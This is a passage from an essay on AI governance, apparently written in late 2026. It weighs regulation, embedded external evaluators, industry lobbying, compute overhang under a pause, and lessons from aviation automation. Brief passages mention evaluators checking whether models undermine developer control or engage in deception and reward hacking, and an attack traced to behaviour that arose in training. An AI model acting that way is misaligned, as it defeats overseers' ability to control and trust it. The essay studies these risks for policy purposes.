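A longer period of useful AI gives people time to learn about the dangers and build institutions to deal with them, but it also gives businesses that would lose money from strict rules time to grow. Collingridge's dilemma is that a technology's harms are hard to predict early on, and by the time they are clear, the technology is hard to control. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei uses this dilemma to explain why Anthropic at first asked only for laws that make AI companies disclose what they are doing. In 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, so a detailed law might have created pointless paperwork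 and missed the real dangers. Amodei thinks the risks are now clear enough for binding rules. If he is right, governments may be starting to lose the ability to impose such rules just as they learn enough to write them.

### How control slips away

Lock-in happens when an early choice becomes too hard to reverse. Sunk investment is one cause. If a company has already built a $10 billion data centre, a limit on training large models leaves it with idle chips and a debt, whereas before construction it could have dropped the plan. Customers get locked in too. A bank that has replaced 2,000 call-centre workers with AI can't rehire them in a week, so it has a reason to oppose any rule that might switch the AI off. Both the company and the bank can pay lobbyists to fight such rules.

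A law review article, *Social Control of Technological Risks*, explains why the lobbying is often one-sided. The benefits of a new technology usually come quickly and go to particular companies and customers, while the harms come later and fall on everyone. The article also describes a related problem in fishing, where political pressure favours the more optimistic estimate when scientists aren't sure how many fish a fleet can safely catch. Evidence about AI is often similarly uncertain, so a government under pressure could choose whichever interpretation lets companies carry on.

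But the article argues that the dilemma is less serious than it sounds. Regulators tolerated millions of dirty cars, but eventually made manufacturers clean them up. Campaigners often lose such fights at first and win later, because the harm becomes harder to deny and engineers show that they can reduce it at a reasonable cost.

This works only if the damage stays reversible while the rules catch up. Smog clears when cars get cleaner, but people might never recover from losing control of a superintelligence. The article also finds that societies have had most trouble with "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities", which describes general AI fairly well. Shen (2026), in *AI Law Competition and Collingridge Dilemma’s Policy Dimension*, likewise argues that AI makes the dilemma worse because it changes quickly, works in ways outsiders can't see and spreads across many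 industries.

### What governments can do

Governments have built most of their AI safety institutions since 2023. The table shows what some of the main ones can do.

| Institution or law | Powers | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute (2023) | Tests models, studies safeguards and advises ministers | Has no legal power to demand a model or stop a release |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (2023) | Tests models and develops standards with companies | Has relied on companies' agreement |
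| EU AI Act (2024) | Makes developers of the most powerful general models assess and reduce serious risks. Since August 2026 the European Commission can fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover and order them to withdraw a model | Doesn't require approval before release |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Makes large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and protects whistleblowers. Fines go up to $1 million per violation | Lets developers choose their own safety standards |
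| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | Makes large developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours. Fines go up to $3 million for repeat violations | Takes effect only in January 2027 |

Amodei also mentions SB 315, a transparency law that Illinois passed in 2026.

None of these would let a regulator test a model and block its release, as regulators do with aircraft and drugs. Amodei wants the US government to have that power. Under Anthropic's proposal, qualified outsiders would test the most powerful models, and the government could block any that failed. The tests would cover four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three arrive sooner.

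Some of the fines are also small. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, more than 14 times that of a year earlier, according to *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). At that rate, the company takes about 16 minutes to bring in enough revenue to pay California's maximum fine for one violation. The EU's fine of 3% of a year's revenue would be about $1 billion at the same rate, which would matter even to a company of that size.

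Laws also take a long time to start working. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, about 19 months before it takes effect. Anthropic estimates that in six of those months, the share of its AI research led by Claude rose from less than 1% to 26%.

### Inspectors inside the companies

Private inspectors have gained access to AI companies much faster than governments have gained powers over them. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff have desks and computers at Anthropic and can use roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's risk team, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). Anthropic doesn't pay METR, and METR refuses donations from AI companies and their employees.

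Having evaluators inside AI companies matters because problems can start long before a model is finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack began much earlier in development, so testing only the final version of the model couldn't have caught it.

Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can make METR remove certain kinds of information, and it did so heavily in METR's November assessment. METR had kept the right to say that information had been removed and whether its conclusions depended on it. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, although it found some removals hard to describe without revealing the information itself. Readers therefore know roughly how much is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement of it.

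Altman promised in September that OpenAI would give outside evaluators the same kind of access. The arrangements that followed in November are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. Each has an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to investigate whether an AI company's models try to undermine its control over them. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses that its staff are allowed to explain publicly the limits on their work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking.

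NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, but is glad that OpenAI chose credible assessors when it didn't have to choose any.

The arrangement was voluntary, which is also its main weakness. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to supervisors who work inside large banks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that the law requires banks to have these supervisors, and that banks fear the fines. Karpf thinks evaluators without that backing will end up more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's misleading accounts. Evaluators who sit beside much better-paid engineers may also start hoping for a job at the company.

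Karpf wrote this in September, and METR's conduct since then is some evidence against it. In its November review of Anthropic's risk report, METR publicly disagreed with the company about whether Anthropic's models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. An inspector hoping to please Anthropic would probably have kept quiet, particularly two weeks before the company sold shares to the public. But Karpf's point about the law still holds, because Anthropic could end METR's access. Nobody yet knows how either company would treat an assessor who said its most valuable model was too dangerous to release.

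### The money at stake

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising about $81 billion in the largest IPO on record, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). After the first day of trading, it was worth about $1.75 trillion.

That is more than 50 times its annualized revenue for the first half of the year. Investors will pay so much only if they expect the company to grow enormously, so they would lose money if a law or an agreement kept it at its present size. Anyone who holds shares now, including pension savers and Anthropic's own staff, has the same reason to dislike a slowdown.

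Data centres tie up even more money. Early in 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined total of roughly $650 billion that year, mostly on data centres and their equipment. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, report that technology shares fell sharply when the November elections raised the prospect of a slower build-out.

Safety institutions have far less money. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, which is a lot for a nonprofit, but Anthropic's IPO raised more than a thousand times as much. Safety institutions also need less, though, because inspecting a model costs much less than building one. A few people with full access to a model and the power to stop its release could do more than a large institute without either.

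### What the midterms showed

The AI industry should have done well in the US midterm elections of November 2026 if money alone decided policy. Two networks of super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections, campaigned on AI. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has substantial backing from Anthropic.

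*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries. More than $20 million of this went toward the race of Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act who was running for Congress. Leading the Future spent about $8 million opposing Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry network gained little.

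Both networks then became much more cautious. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future's largest expenditure in such a race was $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Graham's opponent called her "Data Center Darline" and won.

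Super PACs can claim high success rates by giving money to candidates who were going to win anyway. Fairshake, a network of cryptocurrency super PACs that the AI groups used as a model, is an example. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones (White 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*).

The safety side did better in the election, but it is hard to say how much AI contributed. In one national poll, fewer than 0.5% of voters named AI or data centres as the issue that mattered most to their vote. Democrats won almost everywhere, and most of the Republicans backed by either AI network lost, including those who favoured stronger safeguards. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) concludes that AI didn't decide people's votes outside some local contests.

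But campaigns clearly thought the subject would help them. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races with ads about holding technology companies to account, compared with two such ads from 2020 to 2024. Tech Oversight campaigns for stricter rules, so it has a reason to make the change look large, but even a much smaller rise would be striking.

Voters have been clearest about data centres, which they rejected in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Goldman Sachs warned investors that temporary bans could affect about 45% of the planned growth in US data-centre capacity. These votes show that an industry can become very rich and still lose a public argument. As AI spreads, more people find reasons to resent it, even as more benefit from it. But opponents of data centres mostly worry about electricity bills and jobs, so the votes aren't evidence that people want more alignment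 research.

### What lobbying changes

Companies may have more influence over the details of a law than over an election, because few voters follow the drafting. In 2022 OpenAI told European officials that GPT-3 was "not a high-risk system" by itself, and argued that the AI Act shouldn't treat general-purpose models as high-risk. *Time* magazine obtained documents showing this and reported in 2023 that the version approved by the European Parliament no longer contained wording that treated these models as high-risk, and instead gave their developers a shorter list of duties.

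OpenAI had a reasonable case about GPT-3, which people had used since 2020 without a major accident, so OpenAI's success doesn't prove that it could defeat a government determined to control a much more dangerous model. But a definition written for a weak model can still apply when companies build stronger ones.

American AI bills have also become weaker before becoming law. In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed, and a year later he signed SB 53, a milder bill. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act only after the legislature agreed to changes, including a cut in the maximum fine from $30 million to $3 million. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. The proposal left in place the duties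 for the most powerful general models, which matter more for superintelligence.

The industry also wants to replace state laws. Stan (2026) reports in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* that blocking state rules is a main aim of Leading the Future's spending. President Trump had already signed an executive order against such rules, and *As the US Midterms Approach* describes the order as a challenge to voters in both Republican and Democratic states. But California and New York still have their laws, so the lobbying has so far weakened and delayed regulation more than prevented it.

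### Does waiting add competitors?

Altman also argued in 2023 that companies could coordinate more easily if AGI came soon. A few Western companies led the field, and most of their founders took the risk of catastrophe seriously. A longer wait could bring in companies that care less about that risk, and more of them might be in countries that don't trust each other.

The field has become more crowded. In 2019 the best-known companies trying to build AGI were DeepMind and OpenAI. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and Meta and several Chinese companies now train powerful general models. Rising costs may limit how many more can join, because few companies can afford to train a leading model.

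Yet rivals did agree on outside evaluation in 2026. Altman and Musk both supported Amodei's September proposal to place outside evaluators inside the leading companies, and companies signed a White House accord promising to work with independent evaluators. The Hugging Face attack two months earlier probably helped. A longer period before superintelligence can therefore add rivals while giving them stronger reasons to cooperate, though OpenAI's narrower programme shows that companies can quickly scale back their promises.

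Extra competitors weaken voluntary agreements more than they weaken laws. Any one of fifteen American companies can refuse to agree to a voluntary safety standard, but all fifteen have to follow a standard that Congress passes. No legislature can bind both American and Chinese companies, though, so a growing number of capable countries is a more serious problem than a growing number of companies within one of them.

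### Can profit pay for safety?

Commercial success also funds safety work. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in evaluating AI from inside companies, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). No AI company could have spent that much on inspection before it had customers. But Accenture earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it isn't a neutral inspector. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way of paying them.

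A rich company also has more to lose in court. Victims of a disaster can claim far more from a company worth $1.75 trillion than from a start-up, which may go bankrupt. The threat of lawsuits should therefore make large companies more careful about cyberattacks, fraud and other harms they could survive paying for. Lawsuits are a weaker deterrent against the worst disasters. Nobody could sue after a disaster that killed everyone, and even if there were survivors, a company can't lose more than everything it has, so a $100 trillion disaster would be no worse for its shareholders than a $2 trillion one.

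A company that goes public must disclose its risks to investors, and therefore to everyone else. Much of Anthropic's investor presentation covered its safety measures. A public company also doesn't have to take every profitable risk. "Public companies are allowed to choose not to risk killing everyone too," wrote the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, whom Hashim and colleagues quote.

Staff may find it harder to make that case as the stakes rise. OpenAI fired three employees in October, and one said they had lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). This is one side's account of a dispute. But inspectors depend heavily on employees who will talk to them, so it would matter a lot if other employees concluded that speaking up would get them fired.

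### What would show who is winning

One test of whether safety institutions are gaining on the interests that resist them is whether anyone outside a company has prevented or reversed the release of a profitable model. This is a better measure than the number of institutes, laws and inspectors, because an institute can grow for years without being able to stop anything. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra by its own choice. It would be much stronger evidence of institutional gains if a regulator imposed a similar decision over a company's objections and courts upheld it.

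The inspectors' reports will also provide evidence. METR's table of what it could and couldn't discuss is a baseline, and later reports will show whether Anthropic lets it publish more or less. If OpenAI's assessors publish serious criticism and the company then renews and widens their access, Karpf's fears will look exaggerated. If the pilots end quietly after a few months, the companies will have kept control of what outsiders can see.

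A state that takes 19 months to put a law into effect is falling behind if companies release several generations of models in that time, even if each law is stricter than the last. A government is also falling behind if it can order a company to switch off a model but doesn't dare to because too many hospitals and banks would stop working.

The new Congress will be an early test. Hashim expects it to pass a bill in early 2027 that requires the most powerful models to be tested and approved. If Democrats hold 56 Senate seats, they will need four Republican votes to overcome a filibuster, and the bill will need Trump's signature. Irwin and colleagues also expect Democrats to disagree among themselves. The details of the law will matter more than its passage. A law that lets the government block a dangerous model would be a large gain for safety institutions, while one that overrides the state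 laws and requires only more disclosure would give Leading the Future much of what it failed to win at the polls.

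## Does a long period store up computing power for a sudden jump?

A longer wait for superintelligence could end in a faster takeoff, mainly because an overhang may build up in the meantime. How dangerous this is depends on whether the overhang consists of chips, methods or money.

### What can accumulate

Training a model takes far more chips than running one copy of it. A reader of AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* guessed that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 10,000 chips and could run it on about eight. On those figures, the chips that trained GPT-4 could have run 1,250 copies of it as soon as training finished. The gap widens as models grow, because a model three times the size takes about nine times as much computing power to train but only three times as much to run.

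Chips that could run copies of a new system are one kind of overhang. Companies add to it whenever they buy chips, for any purpose, and can put those chips to use once they have a system worth copying. Commercial AI has made this overhang much larger. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, about 17 times as many as two years earlier. Roughly half of its computing power in 2025 went to serving customers. If OpenAI then built an AI researcher that needed 100 of these chips to run, it could stop serving customers and run about 8,700 copies on the chips they had been using.

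Another kind of overhang consists of chips that could train a larger model. It builds up while a law, or a company's own caution, keeps training runs smaller than the company's chips allow, and it ends when that limit is lifted. Commercial AI keeps this overhang small when there is no limit, because rivals train the largest models they can. If there is a limit, commercial AI adds to the overhang, because customers keep paying for chips that the company can later switch to training fairly easily. Epoch AI calculated that if a company gave training a larger share of its computing power, training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two after growth in its total computing power slowed.

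Methods can also go unused. Researchers may publish an idea that nobody tests on a large model, or two rivals may each keep secret half of a useful combination. Progress can then jump when somebody combines the ideas or gets enough computing power to make them work. Commercial AI mostly reduces this overhang of unused methods, because companies pay engineers to try every promising one. A limit on training runs could let ideas accumulate, but AI Impacts doubts that researchers would find many more of them just because they had stopped building larger models. Some improvements only work, or are only worth using, at a larger scale.

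Money takes the longest to have an effect. Investors hold back while they are unsure that AI will be profitable. A successful product can change their minds in a week, but turning large sums into computing power takes longer. Epoch AI estimated that a company can rent up to $30 million worth of chips almost immediately, but needs about half a year to buy up to $1 billion worth. A new data centre takes one to two years, and a new chip factory takes four to five. Each tenfold increase in scale adds roughly a year. Commercial AI uses up investors' money, but its profits also persuade them to invest more.

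A rich company can avoid some of the wait by taking over chips that someone else has installed. In May 2026, *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (Newman, 2026) reported that Elon Musk's xAI couldn't use one of its giant data centres and was handing it to Anthropic.

Newman also describes the overhang that existed before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Factories were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could easily switch to making chips for AI. A vast amount of text was already digital, and most office work had moved to computers. AI companies drew on all of this, and the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 1,000-fold since the start of 2022.

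Paying customers helped use up that overhang, but they are also creating a new one. They keep chips busy, and their money also pays for data centres that companies can switch to other work. The same chip can run a bank's customer service one day and AI research the next, so it can be fully in use and still be part of an overhang.

### The case for reaching AGI soon

In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), Altman considered the four combinations of short or long timelines and slow or fast takeoff. He thought a short timeline with a slow takeoff was the safest. A short timeline would make coordination easier and leave less spare computing power to speed up takeoff. A slower takeoff would give people more time to learn by experiment how to make AI safe, and to adapt to it.

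A long timeline would be better than a short one if takeoff were equally slow, because people would have ample time at both stages. Altman's defenders doubt that this combination is achievable, since a delay lets chips accumulate and makes a slow takeoff less likely. They also argue that a month during takeoff is worth more than a month before it, because researchers could experiment on very capable systems and legislators could respond to dangers they had seen. If both claims are right, it makes sense for a leading company to use up spare computing power as soon as it can, even if AGI then arrives earlier.

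Readers of Altman's essay disagreed about what he meant by an overhang. One pointed out that companies in 2023 could still have spent far more on training, so an AGI built soon would have plenty of room to expand. Another replied that after a ten-year delay, an AGI might run on a small cluster of chips or even a laptop. The first reader was talking about unspent money and the second about better chips. An early AGI could arrive when companies still have a lot left to spend but chips have improved little.

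Later that year, Nora Belrose used similar reasoning against a pause in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023). Belrose argued that governments would find it hard to stop chip research because people also use graphics chips for games and science. From 2006 to 2021, the chips' performance per dollar doubled about every 2.5 years. If that continued through a pause, it would be 16 times its starting level after ten years and 256 times after twenty. If a government then lifted the pause all at once, companies could use the whole improvement immediately.

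Belrose thinks almost all the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI comes from sudden jumps in capability, so making them even modestly more likely would matter a lot. A government could lift the limit in stages, but Belrose expects politics to make the process hasty or haphazard. Even a careful schedule would let companies' computing power grow faster than it would have without a pause. Matthew Barnett's *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* adds that a longer pause is likely to lead to a larger jump.

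### How large would the jump be?

Suppose a government stops all research on more capable AI for three years and then lets it resume all at once. If computing power doubles every six months, as in Gan's example of the company that starts a year late, it doubles six times during the pause and grows 64-fold. OpenAI's computing power doubled about that often in 2024 and 2025. In Cotra's formula, research speed rises with the square root of computing power when the number of researchers is fixed, so research would resume at eight times its old speed.

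Suppose companies stop expanding and only the chips improve. Epoch AI estimates that since 2023 the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. After three years at that rate, the same budget would buy 3.3 times as much computing power (1.49³), and research would resume at 1.8 times its old speed.

The world as a whole falls between these cases. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was doubling every nine months. After three years at that rate, the chips sold each quarter would have 16 times as much computing power.

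The table shows what would happen if the research still needed for superintelligence would take two years at the old speed. For simplicity, computing power in this example grows only during the pause.

| Growth during a three-year pause | Compute afterwards | Research speed afterwards | Time to finish the research | Superintelligence arrives after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every six months | 64 times | 8 times | 3 months | 3 years 3 months |
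| Doubling every nine months | 16 times | 4 times | 6 months | 3 years 6 months |
| Better chips alone | 3.3 times | 1.8 times | 13 months | 4 years 1 month |

Without a pause, superintelligence would arrive after two years. Every pause in the table therefore delays it, even when research resumes at eight times the speed. But the pauses also shorten the time people have with the strongest systems before superintelligence, from 24 months to between 3 and 13.

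With the fastest growth, people gain 36 months of pause and lose 21 months of the final stretch. If nothing else mattered, the pause would be worthwhile unless a month of the final stretch was worth more than about 1.7 months of pause. With better chips alone, the threshold would be about 3.3 months. Anyone who expects safety research to speed up greatly near the end, as Bostrom does, might value a month of the final stretch above either threshold.

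The square-root rule may overstate the jump because it assumes that researchers can make full use of the new chips straight away. After a pause, AI could quickly catch up to where it would have been without one, or it could resume at the old pace and stay behind. In *Cruxes for overhang*, Zach Stein-Perlman expects something in between. Companies learn from each training run how to do the next one, so a company that skips several sizes will probably waste some of its computing power. A company that had been unable to improve its AI products for years would also have less of the money, data and talented staff that such products bring in.

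The table also leaves out things that would make the jump larger. For example, if researchers spent the pause finding methods that made each chip four times as useful for experiments, the same rule would double every speed in the table.

### Have other technologies jumped?

For AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for jumps of this kind. He wanted cases where something external, such as a war or a law, had stopped a technology while one of its main ingredients kept improving. If overhangs were common, the technology should then have progressed unusually fast until it caught up with its old trend.

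The closest case was the land speed record. It rose steadily until the Second World War began in 1939, then made little progress until 1963. Engineers had meanwhile developed jet engines for aircraft, though private buyers couldn't easily get them until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, which then rose extremely fast for two years but didn't quite reach the old trend. Few people had much money to spend on the record, and Heninger suspects that somebody would have built a jet car sooner if it had mattered more.

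He found nothing similar when governments reversed a ban or loosened their rules. Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, so there is no sign that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper. Nuclear power stations were getting cheaper in the 1960s until stricter safety rules helped push costs up. Supporters of nuclear power think looser rules could make new stations ten times cheaper. If the technology had kept improving at the 1960s rate behind those rules, loosening them should make stations about a million times cheaper.

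Heninger suggests several reasons why such jumps are rare. Governments often extend temporary bans or replace them with permanent rules. In 1974, for example, the US National Academy of Sciences called a halt to experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Scientists agreed on guidelines the next year, and experiments resumed under stricter rules than before. A ban can also drive away investors and students, who may not return when it ends. Finally, chipmakers would probably invest less during an AI pause, because AI companies are among their main customers and Google's TPU chips have no use outside AI.

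Heninger concludes that an overhang is possible after an AI pause but shouldn't be expected by default. His survey is evidence against Belrose's prediction, but AI may be unusual. One reader of AI Impacts replied that many technologies are limited mainly by how hard they are to design, while AI may depend mostly on computing power, which keeps getting cheaper.

The survey is also less reassuring about a pause caused by scientists getting stuck. Heninger found that optical cables had improved steadily, stalled, and then rapidly caught up with their old trend. They stalled because the next generation needed three changes at once, while earlier generations had mostly needed one. He set this case aside because he was interested in government policy. But a missing idea is one of the two things that could cause a long useful period. If Byrnes is right that superintelligence needs a different kind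 of AI, the world may already be full of data centres built for language models when someone invents it. Their chips might work poorly for the new AI, although chips designed for video games turned out to work well for neural networks.

A long useful period also weakens Heninger's point about chipmakers. In 2015 few people paid to use general AI models, so a ban on training larger ones would have removed much of the reason to buy chips for them. By 2025 about half of OpenAI's computing power was serving customers, who would still want the existing models if the company couldn't train stronger ones. The more useful AI becomes before training is capped, the more chips companies will probably keep buying under the cap.

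### Thresholds and Altman's chips

Yudkowsky and Soares think it would be suicidal to hurry to avoid an overhang. In *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, from the online supplement to their book, they argue that AI could cross a threshold even if companies had used every chip as soon as they got it. An AI that needs a large share of the world's computing power might be clever enough to find much better algorithms and chip designs. Soon afterwards there could be a thousand AIs smarter than people and thinking thousands of times faster. They see plenty of room for such gains because a modern data centre uses as much electricity as a small city, while a person uses about as much power as a large light bulb.

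They also point out that the end of a training run frees the training chips to run copies of the model. An early AGI would therefore have an overhang too, though a smaller one than an AGI that arrived after decades of data-centre construction. If they are right about thresholds, using up chips early would bring superintelligence closer without reliably slowing takeoff, and researchers would lose years they could have spent working, including on problems that need serial time.

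Altman's later behaviour was hard to reconcile with his argument. In early 2024 he tried to raise $7 trillion for AI chips and data centres. *Sam Altman’s chip ambitions undercut OpenAI’s safety* argues that a person worried about spare computing power wouldn't try to create so much more of it. Its author later added that OpenAI made deals in 2025 for up to $1.5 trillion of computing power. Yudkowsky and Soares call Altman's 2023 reasoning an excuse for moving fast.

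Altman could reply that chips in constant use aren't an overhang. They aren't idle, but OpenAI could still take them from its customers to run copies of a new system. The argument isn't false just because Altman abandoned it, but it has become less relevant. In 2023, an early AGI would have arrived when OpenAI had the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s. An AGI built in 2027 would still be early compared with most 2023 forecasts, but it would have far more computing power available to it.

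### The shortage of 2026

For most of 2026, AI companies complained of having too few chips. *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that people had worried in late 2025 that technology companies were overspending, but that by April 2026 leading AI companies feared they had bought too little computing power. In August, Nvidia forecast that its revenue would grow by about 70% the next year and said its customers' plans pointed to a doubling. *What Nvidia’s Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania* (Martin, 2026) reported that the main obstacle was a shortage of memory chips and that some buyers faced waits of up to a year. Calls in September for slower AI development had no visible effect on demand.

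The shortage is good evidence that companies weren't leaving many chips idle or holding back from larger training runs they could easily afford. To that extent, it supports the idea that commercial AI reduces an overhang. But it doesn't show how many chips companies could move from serving customers to a new system, and that number grew all year.

By the end of November the shortage seemed to be easing. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described "a sudden overhang of supply". According to a summary by the Chinese news agency 财联社, *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026), rental prices on multi-year contracts for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had fallen by 30–40% within weeks. The summary also said that new US export controls had left extra chips in the American market, while higher borrowing costs and delays in building data centres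 had reduced demand. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reported that some AI start-ups were quietly trying to pass on servers they had rented.

A few weeks of lower prices don't prove that the shortage is over, and not all prices fell. In the week to 28 November, the rental price of Nvidia's B200 chip rose by 4.7% while the newer B300's fell by 5.7%, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Musk confirmed that SpaceX had cut its prices for small clusters but said that large clusters for training were still getting more expensive. Companies can run copies of a finished model on small clusters, so cheap small clusters would help a company that suddenly had an AI capable of doing useful research to run more copies of it.

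The fall in prices also somewhat supports Heninger's argument about chipmakers. 财联社 expects cloud companies to order fewer chips from Nvidia if rents keep falling, which suggests that a drop in demand could slow the growth of computing power fairly quickly. A pause that stopped companies from selling AI services would therefore probably leave a smaller overhang, perhaps closer to the table's case in which only chips improve. If a pause only capped training, and OpenAI's roughly one billion users kept using the existing models, companies would have much more reason to keep adding computing power.

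## What do earlier cases of automation show?

AI companies have about fourteen years of experience with increasingly useful neural networks. Airlines, power companies, stock exchanges and carmakers have spent longer moving from simpler machines to more powerful or more automated ones. Their records show how well experience with the simpler machines prepared people for the later ones.

### Aviation

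Aviation is the best example of an industry that learned. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra (2024) calculated that an airline passenger's chance of dying each time they boarded a plane fell from about 1 in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. The airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), reports that the fatal accident rate has continued to fall, from one per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025.

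Better engines, radar and flight simulators explain part of this. Nobody knows exactly how much accident investigators contributed, but it is clear how they did. Since 1951 an international agreement has directed countries to investigate crashes to prevent future ones, not to assign blame. US airlines must report accidents and certain serious incidents to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which is independent of the regulator and can criticise it.

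Investigators also learn from near misses. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way into Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's. In response, the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), started a confidential reporting system in 1976. NASA runs the system because NASA cannot punish pilots.

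Even so, pilots were badly prepared for one of the situations that automation created. On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. According to the *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French investigation agency, ice crystals probably blocked the speed sensors, and the autopilot switched itself off. The speed readings were wrong for about a minute at most, and the engines and controls kept working. But the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift, and the plane hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot switched off. Neither copilot had practised flying by hand at high altitude, which is the problem Bainbridge had described in 1983.

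The stall alarm made things worse. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computer treated the alarm's input readings as invalid and silenced the alarm. Lowering the nose was the right response, but it made the readings valid again and restarted the alarm.

Airbus and Air France already knew from earlier incidents that the sensors could ice up, and Air France had fitted the first improved ones to a plane two days before the crash. But they had overlooked how crews, the backup when the sensors failed, were reacting. In the earlier incidents, pilots had repeatedly failed to follow the procedure for unreliable speed readings. Their planes had stayed roughly on course anyway, so everyone involved had considered the risk under control, the BEA found.

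The inspectors failed with the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these planes crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, new software that could push the plane's nose down without the pilots' input. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) describes how Boeing managers approved a more powerful version of MCAS in March 2016. Hours later, the company got the FAA's permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed didn't know about the more powerful version.

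The FAA had delegated much of its checking to Boeing employees. Four of them knew that a Boeing test pilot had once taken more than ten seconds to react to an MCAS fault in a simulator, while federal guidance assumed four seconds. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that any of them had told the FAA. In a 2016 survey, 39% of respondents in this role said they had experienced undue pressure.

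Democratic staff wrote that account, but the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General also found that these employees weren't independent enough. It added that the FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, even though the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process.

The 737's long record made it easier for Boeing to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. The FAA had first approved the 737 in 1967, and the MAX was its twelfth derivative. Minutes of a 2013 meeting record a warning that calling MCAS new might mean more certification and training. The watchdog recommended updating the rule for changed versions of old aircraft, and still lists that recommendation as open. Senate Commerce Committee investigators concluded that, during work on the repair, Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's tests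 of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure.

### Nuclear power

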